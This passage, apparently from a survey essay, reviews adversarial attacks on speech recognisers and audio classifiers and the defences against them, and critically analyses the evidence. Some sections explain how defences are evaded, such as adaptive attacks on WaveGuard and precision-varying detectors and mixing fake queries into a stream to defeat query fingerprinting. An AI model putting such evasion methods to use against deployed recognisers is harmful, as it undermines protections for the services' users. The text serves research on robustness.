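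Kereliuk and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples are so densely packed in this high-dimensional space that training on a few doesn't protect against the rest. The training examples were also much weaker than the attack used in the test, which could take up to 100 steps. The team skipped the repair that makes an altered spectrogram correspond to a real sound, so the networks were trained on inputs that no recording could produce. The experiment is good evidence against this simplified version of adversarial training, but not much evidence about the full method.

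Hoedt and colleagues used many steps instead of one in their 2025 study of music emotion. Their networks rate excerpts of film music for eight qualities, such as anger, tenderness and tension. They compared three kinds of model:

- An ordinary network predicts the eight ratings directly from a spectrogram.
- An interpretable network first predicts seven musical properties that people can judge, such as melodiousness, dissonance and rhythmic complexity. It then computes each emotion rating as a weighted sum of the seven.
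- An adversarially trained network has the ordinary design but also trains on altered recordings in every fifth pass through the data, with up to 50 attack steps for each.

Another network was trained with the interpretable design but without being taught the seven properties, to check whether the design alone made a difference. The test attack took up to 1,000 steps to push the ratings as far as possible from the correct ones, at a signal-to-noise ratio of about 32 to 37 dB.

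| Model | Correlation with human ratings, ordinary music |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.73 |
| Interpretable design, properties not taught | 0.70 |
| Interpretable | 0.67 |
| Ordinary, adversarially trained | 0.67 |
| Interpretable design, properties not taught, adversarially trained | 0.66 |

Under attack, errors grew the most in the two unprotected models, and some ratings fell far outside the scale. Errors grew much less in the adversarially trained models and in the interpretable model, even though the interpretable model had not been trained on adversarial examples. Hoedt and colleagues conclude that interpretable models can be about as robust as adversarially trained ones with less computation.

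More varied training data, rather than interpretability, could explain why the interpretable network was more robust. It learned the seven properties from 5,000 clips, while the other networks trained only on the 360 film music clips. A fairer comparison would give the ordinary network an equally large second task with labels that have no musical meaning.

The attack may also have been weaker than its 1,000 steps suggest. Each step moved every sample by 0.002, but the limit on the total change was 0.001, so after the first step every sample is at its upper or lower limit and later steps can only flip it between the two. Smaller steps might have done more damage, possibly to the protected models too. The differences between the interpretable and ordinary models were highly significant in a t-test, but the test appears to count the same 36 clips ten times, once for each training run, which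 exaggerates the certainty.

### Training speech recognisers on adversarial examples

The best recent figures for speech come from Nafez and colleagues, who showed that attacks on a public recogniser carry over to private, fine-tuned copies. They tested ordinary adversarial training as a remedy and then designed their own version, TransferBreaker. These are averages over four models and three languages, with perturbations computed on the public models:

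| Fine-tuning | WER, ordinary speech | WER under attack | Share of attacks at which it pays off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.4% | 92.6% | |
| Adversarial | 20.3% | 42.8% | 7% |
| TransferBreaker | 18.9% | 27.8% | 4% |

TransferBreaker exploits the fact that the attacker starts from a model the defender also has. It minimises

$$L\big(f(x),y\big)+\lambda_1 L\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)+\lambda_2\,\frac{1}{d}\big\lVert h(x+\delta)-h_{\text{pub}}(x)\big\rVert_2^2$$

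The first two terms train the private model f to transcribe both the ordinary and the altered recording correctly. In the last term, h is the output of the private model's encoder, h_pub is the output of the public model's encoder, and d is the number of values in each. This term pulls the private model's encoding of the altered recording towards the public model's encoding of the original. Half the time, δ is computed from the public model alone. The other half, the search for δ starts mainly with the public model's gradient and shifts towards the private model's, which yields perturbations that work on both models.

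The 27.8% applies to an attacker who does exactly what the model was trained to resist. Nafez and colleagues also tested two models in Polish and Portuguese against attackers who knew more. The table gives the average of the four results.

| What the attacker has | WER with TransferBreaker |
|---|---|
| No attack | 17% |
| The public model | 26% |
| Also the training method, with other speech data | 45% |
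| Also the private training data | 49% |
| The private model's parameters | 58% |

An attacker who knows the method can train an imitation of the private model and attack that, which nearly doubles the error rate. Against an attacker who has the parameters, TransferBreaker does no better than ordinary adversarial training, and both average a 58% error rate. TransferBreaker still helps considerably, since the same attacks made on the public models pushed the unprotected versions to between 84% and 110%, but a recogniser that gets more than half the words wrong isn't usable.

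Training also takes longer. One pass through 30 hours of Polish speech takes Whisper medium 25 minutes with ordinary fine-tuning, almost three hours with adversarial training and more than five with TransferBreaker. Better accuracy on poor recordings partly offsets the loss on clean speech. After heavy telephone-style compression, all three TransferBreaker models tested made fewer errors than their ordinary counterparts.

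Nafez and colleagues didn't test attacks that try to make the model transcribe a sentence the attacker chose. They also trained each model only once because of the expense, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

### Adding noise, and what a guarantee covers

Randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the input, can drown out a carefully balanced perturbation, and it suits Whisper because Whisper copes well with noise. Olivier and Raj tried it on Whisper base, with noise of standard deviation σ:

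| Defence | WER, ordinary speech | WER, PGD at 40 dB | WER, PGD at 35 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% | 80.4% | 90.3% |
| σ = 0.02 | 9.6% | 21.4% | 35.6% |
| σ = 0.03 | 18.9% | 27.8% | 37.6% |

The milder noise removed more than half of the errors under attack but nearly tripled the errors on ordinary speech. At 35 dB it would reduce errors overall only if at least about one recording in ten were adversarial. The stronger noise was worse in every column because the noise itself caused many of the mistakes.

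Olivier and Raj don't say whether their attack averaged its gradient over many samples of random noise, as an attacker who knew about the smoothing would. If it didn't, the error rates under attack make the defence look stronger than it is.

Smoothing is popular because it can come with a mathematical guarantee, which most defences lack. For a classifier, the defender runs many noisy copies of a recording through the model and takes a vote. If one label wins with probability p, above one half, then no perturbation smaller than

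$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the winner. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and ‖δ‖₂ measures the size of the perturbation.

This limit is very small for audio. A five-second recording with an average amplitude of 0.1 has ‖x‖₂ of about 28. With σ = 0.02 and a label that wins 99% of the votes, R is 0.047, which corresponds to an SNR of 56 dB. A perturbation at 35 dB is eleven times as large, and raising the label's vote share to 99.9999% only doubles R. Any protection at 35 dB is therefore an experimental result that the theorem does not guarantee.

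The guarantee also means only that the answer will stay the same, even if it was wrong. Extending it to speech is harder, because noisy copies of one sentence may produce many slightly different transcripts, with none clearly the most common. The guarantee covers only small additions to the waveform, as Olivier and Raj point out for this type of limit. Playing a short sound before the speech shifts every later sample, so the change is very large by this measure even if the sound is quiet. A filter or a resynthesised voice can also exceed the limit.

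### Changing the recording and comparing transcripts

A detector can exploit the fragility of adversarial examples without having to recover the right words. *WaveGuard* transcribes a recording x, alters it with some transformation g, transcribes it again and raises an alarm if

$$d\big(C(x),\,C(g(x))\big)>t$$

where C is the recogniser, d is the share of characters that differ and t is a threshold. Ordinary speech should survive a mild change with its transcript mostly intact.

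Hussain and colleagues tried five transformations. The simple ones lower the sampling rate and restore it, round the samples to 6 bits, or weaken very low and very high frequencies. A fourth reduces the recording to a mel spectrogram and rebuilds a waveform from it, which means guessing the phases. The fifth, linear predictive coding, treats the voice as a sound source followed by a filter, roughly the vocal cords and the vocal tract. It predicts each sample from the previous ones,

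$$x(n)=\sum_{k=1}^{p}a_k\,x(n-k)+e(n)$$

keeps only the filter numbers aₖ for each 25-millisecond stretch, and regenerates the speech by sending random noise through the filter.

Every transformation worked against attackers who didn't know about the detector. Each correctly classified at least 98% of a balanced mix of ordinary clips and Carlini and Wagner's examples, and at least 95% when the mix instead used Qin and colleagues' examples, which were made to survive room echoes. Accuracy was lower for universal perturbations, at 83% to 92%, because they only garble the transcript and so contain no chosen sentence for the transformation to disrupt.

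Hussain and colleagues then adapted the attack, asking for the target sentence t* both before and after the transformation:

$$\text{minimise } c\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2+c_1\,L(x+\delta,t^*)+c_2\,L\big(g(x+\delta),t^*\big)\quad\text{such that } \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty<\varepsilon$$

This defeated the simple transformations. The mel and linear-prediction versions failed only when the added noise became clearly audible. Both discard most of the waveform and keep what people need to understand speech, so a perturbation must change something speech-like to survive. This explanation is plausible, and the test was much more demanding than most at the time. Still, the same people designed both the defence and the attack, and an outsider may find a quieter attack that works, as happened with Yang's test.

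A newer detector changes the recogniser instead of the recording. Computers can store a model's numbers with 32 bits or, to save time and memory, with 16, and the rounding differs slightly between formats. Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, found that changing the format is often enough to disrupt an adversarial example. They used three formats and either picked one at random for each recording or ran the recogniser in all three and compared the transcripts.

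Picking one of three formats at random hardly affects accuracy on clean speech, but it protects very little. For ten of the twelve English models, the WER stayed practically the same, and in the worst case it rose from 2.9% to 3.8%. Under attack, the models still produced the attacker's exact sentence in 34% to 73% of cases with Carlini and Wagner's attack, and in up to 88% with a masked attack. An attacker who prepares for one format will be right a third of the time, so the success rate can hardly fall much below that.

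Comparing the three transcripts works better. Researchers usually score detectors by AUROC, the chance that the detector rates a random adversarial recording as more suspicious than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On German speech, Pizarro and colleagues compared their detector with DistriBlock, which measures how uncertain the recogniser's predictions are for each piece of text, and with two combinations of the methods. SNR here is an average over short stretches of the recording.

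| Detector | AUROC, ordinary attack | AUROC, adaptive attack | SNR, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three number formats | 0.86 to 0.94 | 0.47 to 0.48 | 17 to 19 dB |
| DistriBlock | 0.95 to 0.96 | 0.68 to 0.70 | 15 dB |
| Both scores together | 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.63 to 0.64 | 8 to 10 dB |
| Uncertainty in all three formats | 0.95 to 0.96 | 0.47 to 0.53 | −1 to 4 dB |

The adaptive attacks always produced the attacker's chosen sentence. Evading the three-format detector took only 1 to 2 dB more noise than the ordinary attack, which averaged 19 to 20 dB. The last combination forced the attacker to add noise almost as loud as the speech, which Pizarro and colleagues conclude people would easily hear.

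If that result holds, the defence is useful because a noisy attack is no longer hidden. But the adaptive attacks ran for only 1,000 steps, compared with 4,000 for the ordinary ones, even though their problem was harder. A longer search usually finds quieter solutions, so I would want to see the same test at 4,000 steps or more before relying on the −1 dB figure.

Another option is to run several different recognisers and look for disagreement. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists a system called MVP-EARS that does this. This defence depends on attacks failing to transfer between recognisers, and it made more sense before self-supervised pretraining gave many of them shared weaknesses.

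### Watching for repeated queries

Black-box attackers often send a service many slightly different versions of one recording. In *Towards the Universal Defense for Query-Based Audio Adversarial Attacks*, Guo, Sun and colleagues (2023) proposed looking for that pattern. Their system keeps fingerprints of the last 75 recordings, made from spectrogram peaks, much like Shazam's. If a new recording resembles the stored ones too closely on average, the service can warn or block the sender.

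Guo and colleagues tested four attacks and measured the share of each attack's queries that fell in batches the system flagged. The share was 98% for *CommanderSong*, 85% for Devil's Whisper, 84% for Qin's attack and 83% for Carlini and Wagner's. Adding moderate noise raised the average above 90%.

Three of those four attacks are white-box, however. Their "queries" are steps of a gradient search that an attacker would run on a private copy of the model, where the service can't detect them. Only Devil's Whisper, which uses a stand-in model to attack commercial assistants, resembles the situation the defence is meant for.

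The system also has an easy way around it. Guo and colleagues mixed unrelated recordings into the stream of queries:

| Unrelated recordings in the stream | *CommanderSong* | Devil's Whisper | Qin and colleagues | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 85% | 84% | 83% |
| 25% | 98% | 80% | 84% | 82% |
| 50% | 76% | 33% | 84% | 80% |
| 60% | 5% | 0% | 3% | 0% |

The paper concludes that fake queries can't evade the defence, but its own figures show that they can. Devil's Whisper needs about 150 real queries, so if 60% of all queries were fake, the attacker would send 375 in total, which is still a small number. The false-alarm setting is also doubtful because it was chosen using unrelated clips in random order. Real customers send similar recordings for innocent reasons, such as saying "turn on the lights" every evening or uploading five edits of one podcast.

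Attacks that transfer from a public model need no queries at all, and neither does a universal sound trained on one.

### Cleaning the recording first

A defender can also try to remove the perturbation. AudioPure does this with a diffusion model, a generator trained to turn noise into speech in small steps. It adds some noise to the recording to mask the perturbation, then generates clean speech from the noisy recording.

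Nafez and colleagues tested a diffusion method of this kind and CleanUNet, an ordinary speech denoiser, on a Portuguese version of Whisper medium. They generated the perturbations using the public model, without accounting for the cleaning.

| Defence | WER, ordinary speech | WER under attack | Share of attacks at which it pays off |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 83.6% | |
| CleanUNet | 14.2% | 62.5% | 7% |
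| Diffusion | 29.4% | 54.4% | 37% |
| Adversarial training | 16.1% | 42.9% | 8% |
| TransferBreaker | 15.1% | 21.7% | 4% |

The diffusion method more than doubled the errors on ordinary speech and still left more than half the words wrong under attack. The generator has to replace whatever the added noise destroyed, and it sometimes produces the wrong sounds. CleanUNet did less harm but removed less of the attack, perhaps because it learned to remove street noise and hum rather than faint perturbations shaped by a gradient. Attackers can also target the cleaning programs, which are themselves neural networks, as Schwarzer and colleagues showed with denoisers.

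### An attack the defences were not built for

Most of these defences assume that the attacker adds something small to the waveform. The feature-vocoder attack by Liao and colleagues instead regenerates the whole recording from altered speech features. In June 2026 they tested it and older attacks on defended versions of Whisper-small. The table entries are word error rates (WERs) on English speech. VMI-FGSM is a gradient attack designed to transfer between models.

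| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training, four versions | *WaveGuard* | AudioPure | Vote of number formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 6% | 7% | 6% | 5% |
| PGD | 61% | 8% to 10% | 15% | 8% | 46% |
| VMI-FGSM | 79% | 30% to 39% | 55% | 42% | 78% |
| Muting prefix | 100% | 6% | 8% | 7% | 80% |
| Feature-vocoder | 75% | 67% to 71% | 57% | 71% | 79% |

Adversarial training and AudioPure are almost perfect against PGD, and they raise the word error rate (WER) on ordinary speech by only about one point. They are less effective against VMI-FGSM and do little against the feature-vocoder attack. *WaveGuard* did best against that attack, but it is meant to detect adversarial recordings, and WER doesn't show how many of these it would detect.

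The same pattern appeared on Mandarin, where the new attack caused character error rates of 65% to 75% under every defence. (One Mandarin figure must be wrong. AudioPure supposedly gives a 28% error rate on ordinary speech but only 6% on the same kind of speech with a muting prefix in front.)

All the attacks in this comparison were made using the undefended model, so none was adaptive and the low numbers are hard to trust. A muting prefix rarely works on any model other than the one it was trained for. Adversarial training changes the model's parameters, so the drop from 100% to 6% may show only that the prefix was trained for different parameters. An attacker with access to the defended model could train a new prefix. In Nafez's experiments, adversarial training protected less well when the attacker used the defended model's gradients.

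The feature-vocoder attack was also tested without being adapted to any of the defences, but it got past them anyway, so an adapted version should do at least as well. Training on feature-vocoder examples might help. Liao and colleagues call for defences of that kind but did not build one.

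## What do the attacks show about what audio classifiers have learned?

Prinz and Flexer attacked an instrument classifier that labelled 83.5% of clips correctly, yet a barely audible perturbation could make it label a hi-hat as an accordion. They argue that because the hi-hat is still plainly audible after the attack, something other than the instrument must have determined the label. On this view, the classifier relies on something that merely correlated with the labels in their 799 clips, and its 83.5% accuracy does not measure how well it recognises instruments.

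### Clever Hans

The argument goes back to Sturm's (2014) *On horses in MIR* (music information retrieval), which defines a "horse" as a system that appears to perform a human feat, such as recognising genre, but uses irrelevant characteristics of the recordings. The name refers to Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. According to Queen Mary University of London's *How music listening programs can be easily fooled*, people tended to bow slightly as they asked a question and straighten up when Hans reached the right number. Hans had learned to start and stop at those movements. Counting his correct answers could never have revealed this. The investigator found the cause by keeping the questions the same and changing how people asked them (Sturm and Flexer, 2023, *Validity in Music Information Research Experiments*).

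Sturm (2014), in *A Simple Method to Determine if a Music Information Retrieval System is a "Horse"*, did much the same with three leading music systems. He passed the test recordings through mild random filters until a system's score was either perfect or no better than guessing. Listeners could hear the filtering, but it did not change their impression of the genre. He found the same problem in systems that classify music by emotion.

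A filter adds no knowledge of music, so the perfect scores count against the system as much as the poor ones. But the procedure selects filters by their effect on the score. If a random filter has a 20% chance of making a system label a difficult song correctly, the chance that at least one of 20 filters does so is about 99%. The experiment therefore shows that irrelevant changes to the audio can control the system's answers, but not that a typical change of microphone would ruin them.

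### What does a high score measure?

A classifier can score far above chance without recognising genre, by exploiting similarities between training and test recordings that come from how the collection was assembled. All 100 pop excerpts in GTZAN, for example, come from just four artists. Kereliuk and colleagues calculate that guessing would match their random forest's 49% on GTZAN less than once in 10⁶² tests. This rules out guessing but not the use of such similarities, though researchers often take scores far above chance as evidence that a classifier has learned about genre.

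Kereliuk and colleagues call it circular to argue that any clue that predicts the label is relevant. On that argument, the clues count as relevant only because the score is high, and the score is supposedly high because the clues are relevant. They add that a system meant to help people find music is of little use if it doesn't describe music the way its users hear it.

Sturm and Flexer borrow three terms from the theory of experiments to describe what can go wrong:

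- Internal validity is the truth of a claim about what caused a result.
- External validity is the truth of the claim that the same cause would have the same effect with other recordings, people or conditions.
- Construct validity concerns whether the experiment measures what the researcher wanted to measure.

Prinz and Flexer say their attacks expose a lack of internal validity, because the instrument did not cause the label, and of external validity, because the results don't carry over to slightly altered sounds.

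Sturm and Flexer illustrate the terms with BALLROOM, a collection of 698 excerpts of dance music with eight labels, such as "waltz" and "tango". They trained several simple classifiers on 13 numbers that describe how the beats and note onsets in a recording repeat. The classifiers got 66% to 72% of the labels right, compared with about 12% for guessing, so they had learned something about BALLROOM. They could have used tempo instead of recognising rhythms, because the music was for dance competitions, whose rules set a tempo for each dance. When Sturm and Flexer changed the tempo of the test recordings without changing the pitch, the accuracy changed too, so the classifiers had relied at least partly on tempo.

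Deep networks can also learn shortcuts in the data. Queen Mary University of London describes a system that was 88% accurate on seven rhythms but had learned such a shortcut. Kereliuk and colleagues report that they could make a deep network trained on the BALLROOM dataset score perfectly or no better than chance by changing the tempo by at most 6%.

Tempo is a poor clue for a system meant to identify rhythms, but a good one for a system meant to choose music for dance competitions. Competition rules require a Viennese waltz to have 174 to 180 beats per minute. Slowing one by 6%, from 177 to 166, leaves the rhythm unchanged but makes the music unsuitable for competition. Sturm and Flexer describe a genre classifier that relied on a more clearly irrelevant clue, sounds too low for people to hear, which apparently came from the way the music collection was made.

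### Does a changed label prove that the clue was bad?

In the tempo experiment, the researchers changed one known property of the music, whereas an adversarial perturbation changes thousands of samples at once, and nobody knows in advance which property of the sound matters to the classifier. Prinz and Flexer conclude that the classifier "must rely on a confounding factor", meaning something correlated with the instrument in their data. That conclusion is too strong, because there are at least two other explanations.

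One comes from research on images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) argues that classifiers use patterns that really do predict the label but that small perturbations can reverse. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let f(x) be the strength of some pattern in the input. The pattern is useful if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]>0$$

and it is robustly useful if this is still true when an attacker chooses the worst small perturbation for each input:

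$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]>0$$

A non-robust pattern meets only the first condition. To show that such patterns matter, the researchers perturbed pictures until a network gave a chosen wrong answer, then relabeled each picture with that answer. A picture of a dog might now be labeled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures alone. Most of the labels look wrong to people, but the new network still did well on ordinary, correctly labeled pictures. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also help identify cats in ordinary pictures.

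The same could be true of instruments. An accordion's reeds might leave a faint regularity in its highest overtones that no listener notices. A classifier that used this regularity would be recognising accordions, but not in the way people do.

The other explanation is the one by Goodfellow and colleagues, in which many tiny changes add up. It can apply even to a classifier that uses only good clues. Suppose a classifier decides between "accordion" (y = +1) and "not accordion" (y = −1) by adding up 80,000 clues, as many as there are samples in five seconds of speech:

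$$s=\sum_{i=1}^{80{,}000} c_i,\qquad c_i=0.01\,y+z_i$$

Each zᵢ is independent random variation with a standard deviation of 1. A single clue points to the right answer only 50.4% of the time, but the total for an accordion averages +800 with a standard deviation of 283, so the classifier is right 99.8% of the time. If an attacker lowers every clue by 0.02 (2% of its typical size, or an SNR of 34 dB), the average total falls to −800, and the classifier is right only 0.2% of the time. Random changes of the same size would typically shift the total by only about 6.

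This imaginary classifier has no confounding factor, and its score of 99.8% validly measures how well it recognises accordions in ordinary recordings. A changed label alone therefore can't prove that a classifier relied on accidental patterns in its dataset. The example also shows that the two explanations overlap, because each clue is a useful but non-robust pattern.

The poor results of one-step attacks suggest that real audio networks are not simple sums, but small effects can still add up over many steps.

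The example also shows the difference between average and worst-case robustness. Whisper and the instrument classifier were likewise far more robust to white noise than to computed perturbations. The noise in ordinary recordings isn't designed to fool the classifier, so a test on ordinary recordings can still predict performance on similar ones. Prinz and Flexer want a system that recognises instruments in general, including in altered recordings, and the attacks reveal a failure by that standard. Someone who only wants to sort ordinary uploads can accept a lower standard.

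### How could researchers tell the explanations apart?

Several tests could show whether a classifier relies on accidents of its dataset or on real patterns that people don't hear:

| Test | Sign of dataset accidents | Sign of real patterns | Evidence in audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use recordings from a different source | Accuracy falls sharply | Accuracy mostly holds | Large falls for genre |
| Change one suspected clue and nothing else | Accuracy depends on a clue unrelated to the label | Accuracy depends only on clues that belong to the label | Done for tempo |
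| Train on relabelled adversarial examples, then test on ordinary recordings from a different source | Accuracy near chance | Accuracy well above chance | Apparently none |

The evidence that classifiers learn accidental features of their datasets is strongest for genre. Accuracy on GTZAN fell sharply when no artist appeared in both the training and test sets. Sturm and Flexer also cite other genre classifiers that did much worse on collections they had not been trained on. Some of this drop may come from the labels, since people use words like "rock" differently in different collections. In one study that Sturm and Flexer cite, people who sorted songs into 19 genres got between 26% and 71% of them right.

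Instrument labels are less open to dispute, but Prinz and Flexer tested their classifier only on clips from the same collection as its training data.

The second test in the table requires guessing which clue to change. Rodríguez-Algarra and colleagues (2019) developed a more systematic procedure and demonstrated it on GTZAN. It measures how much confounded clues affect the results by combining changes to the experiment with a new way of resampling the data.

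The relabelling test needs recordings from a different source because the standard version can't rule out results caused by quirks of the dataset. If every accordion clip in a collection had the same faint hum, an attack might add that hum to other clips. A network trained on the altered clips would then do well on the collection's own test clips, even though the hum has nothing to do with accordions. The result also depends on the network used to generate the perturbations. *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models* (2020) found that the measured usefulness of non-robust patterns in images changed with how long that network had been trained, so a single failure would not prove that the patterns were useless.

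Adversarial training provides indirect evidence, since it discourages a network from using clues that a small perturbation can reverse. If those clues were accidents of the training recordings, the network should do better on recordings made elsewhere. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) reports such an improvement for birdsong. This result fits that explanation, but adversarial training may also help for other reasons, such as making the network less sensitive to noise in general. The robustness of the interpretable emotion network that Hoedt and colleagues trained is similarly hard to explain, because that network also learned from more clips than the others.

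### Filters instead of noise

The filter attack by Dettmer and colleagues is in effect a gradient-based version of Sturm's experiment. It lowered the accuracy of PaSST and CNN14 on single instrument notes, 35 spoken words and 50 classes of everyday sound. It did so even though both networks had been trained with randomly masked parts of the spectrogram, changes in volume and mixtures of clips, which usually make networks more robust.

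These results help test the idea that attacks work because many tiny changes add up. In a simple sum with equal weights, a computed change to 48,000 samples would have about 220 times the effect of a random change of the same size, but a computed change to the 64 bands that CNN14 uses would have only 8 times the effect. An attack with so few adjustable values still works, so a huge number of them can't be necessary.

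But the filters make larger changes. With ε at 0.1, a filter can change a band by 10%, while the best waveform attacks on the instrument classifier added only about 1% of the recording's amplitude. A fair comparison would give both attacks the same SNR, and Dettmer and colleagues suggest limiting future filter attacks that way.

They trained versions of PaSST on adversarially filtered examples with ten values of ε. Accuracy under attack improved on all three tasks, even when the training filters were weak, and the weaker filters reduced accuracy on unaltered sounds only slightly. PaSST can therefore label most of these sounds while relying less on the exact balance of frequencies. Ordinary training had made it more sensitive to that balance than the tasks required.

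The everyday sounds were the easiest to attack. That collection is also the smallest, with 1,200 training clips, which may have made the networks depend more on how particular clips were recorded. Training on filtered examples took up to ten times as long on the two larger collections.

### Can explanation software find the clue?

Software that explains a classifier's answers might reveal when the classifier relies on a bad clue. LIME, a popular method, estimates which parts of an input most influenced an answer. Praher and colleagues tested it on their singing detector using adversarial examples, because they knew exactly what they had changed to make the answer wrong.

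They divided each spectrogram into 20 rectangular segments, four ranges of frequency by five stretches of time. For each explanation, LIME makes 8,192 copies of the spectrogram and replaces a random selection of segments in each with an average value. It runs the detector on every copy and fits a simple formula to the results:

$$g(z)=b+\sum_{i=1}^{20} w_i z_i$$

Here zᵢ is 1 if segment i is intact and 0 if it has been replaced. A large positive weight wᵢ means that segment i supports the detector's answer.

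LIME worked well when the cause of a prediction was obvious. Praher and colleagues drew symbols on spectrograms of music without singing until the detector labeled them "singing", and LIME correctly identified the drawings as the cause.

It did much worse on adversarial perturbations. Praher and colleagues took the segments that LIME ranked highest and added only those parts of the perturbation to the original spectrogram. If LIME had found the cause, this should have been enough to change the answer again. The table shows how often it was:

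| Change in the answer | Attack computed on | LIME's top three segments | All segments with positive weights | Same number, chosen by size of perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No singing to singing | Waveform | 53% | 86% | 99% |
| No singing to singing | Spectrogram | 41% | 91% | 98% |
| Singing to no singing | Waveform | 21% | 49% | 74% |
| Singing to no singing | Spectrogram | 32% | 44% | 55% |

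Choosing the segments where the perturbation was largest worked better in every case, but this method can't help explain ordinary mistakes, because they involve no perturbation.

In a stricter test, Praher and colleagues used only excerpts where perturbing a single segment changed the detector's answer. LIME identified that segment less than half the time overall, though a random guess would be right only one time in 20. LIME's fidelity score, which measures how well its simple formula matches the detector, was nearly as high for wrong explanations as for right ones, so users can't rely on it to tell which explanations are right.

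The test may be somewhat unfair to LIME, because replacing a segment removes the music in it as well as the perturbation. If the attack only just pushes the detector across its threshold, removing ordinary music elsewhere may also change the answer, and LIME would be right to give that music a high weight. The results are still a serious problem for anyone who wants to know why a classifier made a mistake. *Constructing adversarial examples to investigate the plausibility*, a later study of sounds and images, also found that explanation methods often miss the most relevant parts of the input.

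### Sounds that are the same only to a machine

Researchers have also looked for the opposite of adversarial examples, called model metamers: sounds that a network treats as the same but people hear as different. To make one, they choose a layer of the network and search for a new sound x′ that produces the same values there as a real recording x:

$$\min_{x'}\;\lVert h_\ell(x')-h_\ell(x)\rVert^2$$

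where h_ℓ is the output of layer ℓ. If the network kept the same information as a listener, people should recognise the same word in both sounds.

*Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes a 2023 study in which Feather and colleagues tested two networks trained to recognise 793 spoken words from cochleagrams, which are spectrograms modelled on the inner ear. They made sounds that matched a spoken word's activations in the deep layers. People could hardly recognise the words in these sounds, though the network treated them as practically the same as the originals. Of the changes they tried, adversarial training brought the networks closest to human hearing, but a clear gap remained.

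The networks must therefore ignore some differences that people need to recognise a word. This is direct evidence that they process speech differently from people, but it doesn't show that they rely on accidents of their training data. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports, from experiments with images, that people tend to recognise a network's metamers when other networks recognise them too. Much of what a network ignores is therefore specific to that network, not required by the task. Metamers made to match several networks at once also looked more natural and were easier to recognise. A similar experiment with sound could help separate the quirks of one classifier from patterns that many classifiers share.
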